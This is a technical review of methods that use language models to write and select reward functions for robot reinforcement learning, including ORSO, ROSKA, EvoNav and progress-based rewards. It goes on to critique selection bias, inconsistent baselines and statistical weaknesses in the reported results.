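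The rule has to evaluate rewards whose policies are still learning. Each slice of training continues from where the last one stopped, so a reward's score changes from slice to slice, unlike a slot machine's average payout, which is fixed however often it is played.

GPT-4 writes a new set of rewards once one reward has received a full run's worth of slices, or if the whole set falls too far behind the best earlier policy. Half of the new rewards are rewrites of the best one so far and half are fresh drafts, which reduces the risk of refining a poor early winner.

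#### Regret balancing

The regret of a slice is the gap between the best achievable score and the score of the policy that the slice produced:

$$\text{reg}(\pi) = F(\pi^*) - F(\pi)$$

Summing the regret over a reward's slices gives the total regret from training on it. ORSO's main selection rule, D³RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing), is designed to keep these totals roughly equal across rewards. A bad reward adds a lot of regret per slice, so it should get few slices.

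The rule can't observe regret directly, since nobody knows $F(\pi^*)$. It instead gives each reward $i$ a coefficient $d_i$, which starts at a fixed minimum, and always trains the reward with the lowest value of

$$\phi_i = d_i\sqrt{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ counts its slices so far. After each slice, it checks whether the reward is doing worse than its coefficient allows. Leaving out the margins for noise, the test is

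$$\bar F_i + \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} < \max_j \bar F_j$$

where $\bar F_i$ is the average score over all of the reward's slices. If the inequality holds, $d_i$ doubles. Because $\phi_i$ depends on the square root of $n_i$, a reward with twice the coefficient gets a quarter of the slices.

Suppose reward A learns quickly and then stalls, while reward B starts slowly:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
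|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score of B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A greedy rule that tries each reward once and then trains only the leader stays with A and ends with a score of 5. In this example, D³RB starts both coefficients at 4 and breaks ties in favour of the less-trained reward, or A if both have been trained equally. After one slice each, A's average is 4 and B's is 1. B's average plus its coefficient (1 + 4) is more than A's average, so B's coefficient doesn't double and the two rewards keep taking turns.

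After A's seventh slice, its average is 4.86, and the test adds $4/\sqrt{7} = 1.51$ to give 6.37. B's average over six slices is 6.5, so A fails the test and its coefficient doubles to 8. The next 22 slices all go to B. The switch comes well after B's third slice, when it first scored higher than A, because the averages still include B's poor start. A smaller starting coefficient would delay the switch further. With a value of 2, B fails the test immediately, and the switch takes 22 slices instead of 13.

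#### The guarantee and its assumption

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret of every reward in the set stays below

$$6\,d_*\sqrt{n_*+1} + 5c\sqrt{(n_*+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}$$

Here $n_*$ is the number of slices the best reward has received, $d_*$ is its true regret divided by $\sqrt{n_*}$ (or the minimum coefficient, if that is larger), $T$ is the total number of slices, and $c$ is a constant that allows for noise. The first part is about six times the regret of the best reward. A reward that stays a fixed distance below the optimum adds the same regret with every slice, so its share of the training has to shrink as the search continues. The constants are too large for the result to be very informative about a search of a few hundred slices.

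The proof assumes that, after any number of slices, the best reward's total score is at least as high as any other reward's and its average keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues say their bound holds even if the best reward starts slowly, but under this assumption every other reward has to start at least as slowly. In the example, B's total is behind A's for the first three slices, so the bound doesn't apply. It also doesn't seem to apply to the case the paper uses to motivate ORSO, in which one reward leads early and then levels off below another. An older, weaker bound for D³RB doesn't need the assumption, but it depends on the best reward's worst stretch.

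#### Results

The experiments covered six Isaac Gym tasks with sets of 4, 8 or 16 rewards and budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher than that of uniform training, which trains every reward in full, as Eureka does. ORSO on one GPU matched the human-written rewards in about the same time as uniform training on up to eight GPUs. These times are estimated from the duration of one training update.

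Fifteen runs is a small budget for uniform training, one fewer than the 16 in a single Eureka round, so the 56% figure is weak evidence about searches with 80 runs. The uniform baseline also lacked ORSO's check for broken code, and some of its sets contained many invalid rewards. ORSO's hardware advantage also depends on how many GPUs are available. As published, ORSO trains one slice at a time, so a team with 16 idle GPUs might finish sooner by training 16 candidates in parallel.

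D³RB was the best of five selection rules on average. Exp3, which picks at random with odds that favour high scores, was a close second. Three greedier rules did worse: explore-then-commit, which gives each reward five slices and then trains only the leader; ε-greedy, which trains the leader 90% of the time and a random reward otherwise; and UCB, which picks the reward with the highest sum of average score and a bonus for being rarely trained. Even ε-greedy and explore-then-commit clearly beat uniform training. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from cutting off weak rewards, and less from the exact rule.

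The most convincing test used 96 rewards for Ant and a budget of 15 training runs, enough for only 16% of a run per reward if split equally. Zhang and colleagues then fully trained five policies on each reward. The rewards D³RB had picked across its runs all ranked in the top eight, with scores between 9.55 and 10.24, while the median was about 5.2. On this task, early scores were evidently enough to find a very good reward. Ant's score is forward progress, which distinguishes policies from the first slice of training.

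If every policy scores zero for a long time, no reward fails D³RB's test and all of them get equal shares of training. ORSO then wastes about as much training as a uniform split would, but it doesn't discard a good reward for starting at zero.

### Starting from an earlier policy

Eureka also repeats work between rounds, since a humanoid that learned to stay upright in round one has to learn it again in round two. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, avoid this by starting each new reward from the best policy so far. Their method, ROSKA, mixes that policy's weights with random ones:

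$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the new policy is an exact copy, and with $\alpha = 0$ it starts from scratch. An exact copy may adapt slowly if the old network has converged on one behaviour and the new reward favours another.

The best $\alpha$ differs between rewards, so ROSKA searches for it each time. It trains briefly at six values from 0 to 1, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose more values, and stops after 12 trials of 200 updates each. The full training run then starts from the best mixture. GPT-4o writes rewards in batches of six until one beats the previous best.

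The standard version used 89% of Eureka's training, so the saving was small but the scores were much higher. With less training, ROSKA roughly matched Eureka on the running tasks and still beat it on Shadow Hand:

| Method | Training used | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 100% | 10.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROSKA | 56% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| ROSKA | 74% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 14.4 |
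| ROSKA | 89% | 12.0 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

Always copying the whole policy gave 21.6 on Shadow Hand, most of the way to the full result. On the humanoid it gave only 6.2 (standard deviation 3.8), worse than starting from scratch. The search for $\alpha$ seems to matter mainly because it protects against such failures.

#### Who earned the score?

By the fifth round, ROSKA's policy may have benefited from five rounds of training, while each Eureka policy has had one. The table therefore compares two ways of producing a policy and doesn't show that ROSKA's final reward function is better. A new policy trained on that reward alone might do badly, because ROSKA's policy learned the basic skills from earlier rewards.

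Inherited skill can also mislead the search. Suppose the copied policy already scores 8. A new reward that always returns 0 gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, so the policy stays near 8. A policy trained from scratch with the same reward would score close to 0. If the other new rewards make the policy worse, the constant reward ranks first. Even a real improvement might come from the extra training rather than the new reward.

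*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) copies the current policy into several short branches at fixed points in training. One branch keeps the old reward, and each of the others uses a different proposed reward. A proposal replaces the old reward only if it beats the unchanged branch, so this control adds one branch to each comparison. The system trains teams of agents to collect food in a grid world, and its language model only sets the weights and strength of ready-made reward terms, but the same control would work for free-form rewards.

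This matters a great deal to someone who wants to reuse the reward on another robot, but little to someone who only wants a working policy.

### EvoNav: cheap tests first

*EvoNav* moves most of the rewriting to tests that take almost no training. The robot has to cross a 12-metre square with up to 20 moving people, and a full training run takes 10 million steps. The search keeps eight candidates and puts them through three stages:

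| Stage | How it tests a reward | Training per candidate | Rounds | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Compares rankings of recorded routes | None | 10 | 90.1% |
| II | Trains a small policy | 8,000 steps | 16 | 92.9% |
| III | Trains the full policy | 10,000,000 steps | 3 | 93.2% |

The first stage uses 100 recorded scenes with ten different routes through each. At every moment, a script ranks the routes by fixed rules that put success first, then progress, and collisions last. It also ranks them by the total reward each has collected so far under the candidate reward function. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings. This resembles CARD's check before training, but the scores here guide ten rounds of mutation and crossover. Each round takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

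In the second and third stages, the language model receives measurements such as success rate, travel time and distance from people, and edits each candidate separately. The paper describes the stages as a filter that leaves only a small subset for full training. In its pseudocode, though, all eight candidates pass through every stage, which requires 24 full training runs. Any saving in compute comes from running 26 of the 29 rounds without full training.

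Stage II raised the success rate by 2.8 points with little training. Its 128 short training runs add up to about a million steps, a tenth of one full run if a step means the same thing in both stages. Stage III took 240 million steps and added 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. It cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

When people changed their goals at random, EvoNav's final reward achieved 93.2% success, against 91.4% for CARD, 89.4% for the human-written CrowdNav++ reward and 86.7% for Eureka. The paper reports that EvoNav used 9.2 GPU-hours and CARD used 36. If 24 full runs fit into 9.2 hours, each took at most 23 minutes, and 36 hours would allow about 94. CARD's own experiments trained at most three policies per search, so the two methods probably ran under very different settings, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

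The approach depends on tests that use less compute ranking rewards in the same order as full training. *EvoNav* sets out to check this with rank correlations between stages, but its evidence is a chart of similar score distributions. Similar distributions don't imply a similar order. If four rewards score 90, 91, 92 and 93 in one stage and 93, 92, 91 and 90 in the next, the distributions are identical but the ranking is reversed.

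### Splitting the task into stages

A language model might also write a good enough reward the first time, which would make the search unnecessary. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, try to make this easier by dividing a long task into short ones. In a single answer, GPT-4o lists the subtasks (such as "move to object" and "grasp object"), writes code that identifies the current subtask from the state, and writes a progress function $\Phi$, which counts the finished subtasks and adds a fraction for the current one.

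The agent's reward is the change in progress plus a bonus for success:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus if } s_{t+1} \text{ is a success}$$

This is potential-based shaping, a form that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the progress terms cancel in pairs and leave

$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.007. The total is then almost exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence, so the progress terms guide learning without changing which policy is best. An arm that holds a door handle forever gains nothing from them. If its progress stays at 1, for example, each step adds $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$.

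Rewarding the agent directly for progress brings the problem back. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used $\Phi$ itself as the reward, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the agent's reward kept increasing.

The policy also receives the name of the current subtask, encoded as numbers, which made learning faster. The complete method succeeded almost every time at taking an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while the competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time on both tasks. The comparison included Text2Reward and the benchmarks' expert rewards but no method that searches over several rounds, so it shows that a staged reward can beat other single attempts but not whether it can replace a search.

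The printed example contains a mistake that a search might have caught. In a task of moving an object to a goal, progress climbs towards 3 as the object approaches the goal, but the code for the final subtask sets it to 1. The agent therefore loses about 2 points, before any bonus, on the step that completes the task. Because of the cancellation, this shouldn't change the best policy, but it could easily slow down learning.

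### When early results mislead

ORSO, ROSKA and EvoNav all use a short or simplified run to predict the outcome of a longer one, but a wrong prediction has different consequences in each. ORSO can return to a neglected reward until it replaces the whole set. ROSKA commits to a mixture of weights after trials of 200 updates, so a poor choice weakens one candidate. EvoNav makes 26 rounds of edits before the first full training run, which leaves only three rounds to undo a bad direction. The staged reward doesn't need this kind of prediction, but it depends entirely on one answer from the language model.

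In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction directly. They saved policies at several points in training, made copies of each, trained every copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. The rankings of the rewards were unreliable while the policy was weak. On the cabinet task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward with plenty of intermediate credit, whereas later ones consistently favoured another reward. Training the copies for longer revealed the eventual winner from earlier saved policies, but each comparison then took more training.

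The best reward may therefore depend on how much the agent has already learned. Training briefly on the reward that looked best early on, then switching to one closer to the real task, gave an average peak success of 0.39 on the cabinet task, compared with 0.22 for training on the second reward throughout. These averages come from eight runs that varied a lot, and no single switching time worked for every set of rewards. A search that keeps one reward per policy, as ORSO does, can't find this kind of combination.

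Permanently dropping candidates is riskier than giving them less training. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) tests successive halving, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates, on settings for a different kind of reinforcement learning. Successive halving used about half as much training as trying every setting and did well on most tasks, but it missed the best setting for a four-legged robot. A search can also keep a bad candidate, because a reward can do well early and fail later, as one did in Eureka's throwing task.

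A team can check the prediction on its own task before relying on it. The first round of an ordinary search trains 16 candidates in full and logs their task scores throughout, so a script can compare the ranking at 30% of training with the final one. If the two rankings agree, stopping the worse half at that point in later rounds would cut training by 35%. Sixteen candidates are enough to detect only a strong relationship, and that relationship may change as the rewards improve, so it would be sensible to let a few candidates from the worse half finish in every round.

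## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Each of these searches picks the candidate with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose 16 equally good reward functions each train one policy. Their scores will still differ because the starting weights and exploration are random. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest will be on average $1.77\sigma$ above the true mean. On Shadow Hand, where the standard deviation between training runs is around 0.9, 16 rewards that each have a true mean score of 12 would produce a top score of about 13.6. The excess grows to $2.43\sigma$ for the best of 80 and nearly $3\sigma$ for the best of 400.

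Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, the winner of a batch of 16 looks better than it is by about

$$1.77\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2}}$$

When quality varies three times as much as luck, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by only $0.56\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of luck. When the two vary equally, the excess is $1.25\sigma$, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate. The problem is therefore probably worst in late rounds, when most candidates are rewrites of the same parent and have similar quality.

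Training new policies on the winning reward with fresh random seeds gives an average score that is not inflated by selection, because those runs played no part in choosing the reward. The search may still have picked the wrong candidate.

Ma and colleagues tested each final Eureka reward by training five new policies and averaging their scores, counting the best of ten saved versions of each policy. Every method got the same number of saved versions. Taking the best version is defensible because a user can do the same, but it favours rewards whose training curves go up and down. Eureka's curves were on average less smooth than those of the human rewards, so the rule probably helped Eureka a little. In the throwing log described earlier, the rule would give the reward a success rate of at least 25%, although the policy ended at 3%.

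The paper also gives 95% confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks, based on 100 training runs per method, and concludes that Eureka's advantage is statistically significant. Those runs are five repetitions for each of 20 final rewards, so they are good evidence about those rewards but can't show what a second Eureka search would have found.

### From the search to new seeds

The ablated versions of MLREF show signs of this selection problem, since they often chose rewards that did well in the search but worse in the final test. With the complete method, the reward that won the search was also the best in the test on all three ablation tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the ablated versions overfit, but luck in a single training run would have the same effect. So would the much longer training in the test, because a reward that produces fast learning at first and then a plateau would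 win the search and do worse in the test.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* separates the effects better because it keeps the training length fixed. All training during its searches used one random seed. Afterwards, each final reward trained one policy with that seed and four with new ones. The table gives averages over ten searches, with the result for the search seed first:

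| Task | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt, hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.46 |
| Ant, speed | 5.28 → 5.55 | 6.27 → 5.30 | 8.12 → 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 4.14 → 3.99 | 4.93 → 4.46 | 5.33 → 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.16 |

Both versions of LEARN-Opt got worse on all four tasks, and their scores on the cabinet task fell by more than half. Eureka improved on some tasks and got worse on others. It isn't clear why the two methods differed, since Eureka also selected its winners with a fixed seed.

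The results also varied a lot across the ten searches. The average search did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task, but the best of the ten did better than the default on four of the five tasks, for both Eureka and LEARN-Opt. Whether the searches appear to improve on the default reward therefore depends on whether one reports the average or the best.

The published averages and standard deviations give a rough idea of how many searches a user would need to beat the default reward. If results follow a bell curve, 24% of LEARN-Opt's searches on Ant would beat it, and five searches would have a 75% chance of at least one success. On the humanoid, about one search in 200 would beat it, and ten searches would have only a 5% chance of at least one success.

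Choosing the best of ten rewards again favors those that scored well by chance. The paper picked each method's best reward by its average score on the four new seeds and then reported that same average, while the default reward went through no such selection. LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward scored 0.52 and the default 0.36, each with a standard deviation of 0.35 over four runs. The difference is about two thirds of its standard error, even before correcting for this selection. LEARN-Opt's lead on Ant, 8.07 against 7.04, is more convincing.

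### One baseline, several results

Eureka appears as a baseline in most later papers, and its scores vary widely:

| | R2E experiments | RF-Agent experiments | MLREF experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3-Max | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Eureka on Ant | 6.59 | 5.77 | 12.35 |
| Eureka on Allegro hand | 19.24 | 22.55 | 25.48 |
| Eureka on the cabinet | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Eureka on Shadow Hand | 4.93 | 12.27 | 17.11 |

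On Shadow Hand, the highest reported figure is 3.5 times the lowest. The choice of language model can explain much of this difference. When Chang and colleagues changed only the model, Eureka's score on this task ranged from 0.16 to 7.90.

Training length probably matters too. Liu et al. trained every final policy for 20,000 epochs, whereas Chang et al. and Gao et al. report using the benchmarks' default settings. Chang et al. also chose the number of simulated robots to fill their GPUs' memory, which can change how much experience goes into each update.

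Some of the variation comes from the baselines rather than the language models. The expert-written reward for Shadow Hand scored 6.94 in Chang and colleagues' experiments and 8.56 in Gao and colleagues', a difference of about two standard errors. Training directly on the task score gave −0.34 on the quadcopter in one paper and −1.35 in the other. The human-normalised score is calculated from both baselines, so the same policy can get a different normalised score in each paper.

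Liu and colleagues copied these two reference points from Gao and colleagues. Eureka's score of 12.35 on Ant therefore counts as 1.85 times the expert's gain, compared with 0.85 times in Gao and colleagues' own test. The expert reward might also have scored higher after 20,000 epochs. These problems make the MLREF paper's comparisons with human performance doubtful but do not affect its comparisons among the three methods.

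Papers also use the name "Eureka" for different amounts of search. On the Isaac Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues took the best of five searches with 80 candidates each, while Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used 80 candidates in total. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the LEARN-Opt experiments, the speeds from Eureka's searches on Ant had a standard deviation of 2.17, so taking the best of five would raise the expected speed by about 2.5. Few of the published gaps between methods on Ant are that large.

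Because the papers' experiments differ in so many ways, they can disagree even about which method is better. Gao and colleagues report a clear advantage for RF-Agent over Eureka on ten two-handed tasks. On the same tasks, Liu and colleagues found RF-Agent slightly behind, with an average success rate of 0.651 against 0.664. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates per method, while Liu and colleagues used a stronger model and 80 candidates. RF-Agent's search may help more with a weak model, but the second result isn't enough to establish this, because the differences on individual tasks were large and went in both directions. RF-Agent was ahead by 56 points on pouring from a kettle and behind by 53 on placing an object in a bucket.

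The spread of those differences across tasks gives a standard error of about 0.09 for the average gap, so a gap of 0.013 can't be distinguished from chance. The same is true of MLREF's headline gain of 6.6% on these tasks. Its average is 0.044 above Eureka's with a standard error of 0.07, and it beat Eureka on three of the ten tasks.

### How one task sets an average

R2E's large lead in average normalised score on six Isaac Gym tasks comes mostly from the cabinet. The individual scores below are calculated from Chang and colleagues' published results:

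| Task | Eureka | REvolve Auto | RF-Agent | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.05 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Anymal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Allegro hand | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Cabinet | 3.10 | 5.87 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| **Average** | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| **Without the cabinet** | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
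| **Cabinet limited to 3** | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

(The paper prints 1.85 as REvolve's average, but its own figures for the six tasks give 1.97.)

Policies trained with the expert-written reward opened the cabinet only 12.3% of the time, and those trained on the task score never did. A policy that always opens it therefore gets a normalized score of $1/0.123 = 8.13$, the maximum. This task accounts for 81% of R2E's lead over Eureka and 74% of its lead over RF-Agent. Without it, R2E's lead over Eureka shrinks from 1.03 to 0.23, and its lead over RF-Agent shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11.

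The expert reward's 12.3% success rate is uncertain. It comes from five training runs with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. With R2E's own results unchanged, its six-task average would be 2.16 if the expert reward's true success rate were one standard error higher, and 3.14 if it were one standard error lower.

R2E leads on all six tasks, so its first place doesn't depend on any one of them. That is better evidence than any average. MLREF's average is less reliable, because Eureka comes first when the cabinet task is left out.

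R2E's wins on every task also need a caveat. Chang and colleagues say they chose settings such as the size of the elite pool empirically, and they tested pool sizes on Ant, the cabinet, the Allegro hand and the pen task, all of which are also in the main comparison. A pool of five was best on all four. With a pool of eight, R2E would have scored 0.74 on the cabinet, below RF-Agent's 0.82, and its lead over RF-Agent on Ant would have nearly disappeared. Tuning on the test tasks is another way of selecting on noise, and the competing methods didn't get the same tuning.

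### The expert's side of the comparison

The benchmarks' PPO settings suit the expert-written rewards, which biases the comparison against the generated ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why Eureka's training curves were less smooth. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, the ranking of rewards changed a lot with the discount factor, so some generated rewards might do considerably better with settings tuned for them.

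Comparisons with expert-written rewards put the experts at a disadvantage, because only the search gets to choose among many candidates by task score. Google's AutoRL experiments showed how much re-weighting an existing reward can achieve, so a fairer comparison would use the expert reward after its weights had been tuned over 80 training runs. Beating the published expert reward shows that a search is useful to someone who would otherwise have used that reward, but not that a language model designs rewards better than an expert with the same computing budget.

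### What a fair comparison needs

- **One set-up.** All methods should use the same language model, learning algorithm and training length, and the reference scores should come from new runs in that set-up.
- **Equal total training.** The count should include every restart, so a best-of-five result should compete with other methods given five times the budget.
- **Several complete searches per task.** Papers should report the average search and the best one separately, because a user who can afford only one search will get something like the average.
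- **Separate seeds for choosing and reporting.** This applies to choosing between finished searches as well as between candidates.
- **Separate tasks for tuning.** Pool sizes, schedules and prompts should be fixed before the test tasks come in.
- **Raw scores for every task.** If a normalised average is necessary, it should have a limit per task or come with a median.
- **A tuned expert.** The human reward should get a comparable budget for adjusting its weights, and each finalist a small budget for adjusting the learning algorithm.

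*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* went some way towards this by running earlier methods in one framework with equal training.

Repeating whole searches takes the most compute, and the number needed depends on how much their results vary. If they vary as much as Eureka's and LEARN-Opt's did on Ant, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 in average speed would require about 86 searches per method. At R2E's rate of 3.2 GPU-hours per search on Ant, testing two methods would take about 550 GPU-hours. But when LEARN-Opt used the hand-written score, the standard deviation between its searches fell to 0.41. If both methods were that consistent, three searches each would be enough. A pilot with a few searches per method would show which case applies before anyone runs the full test.
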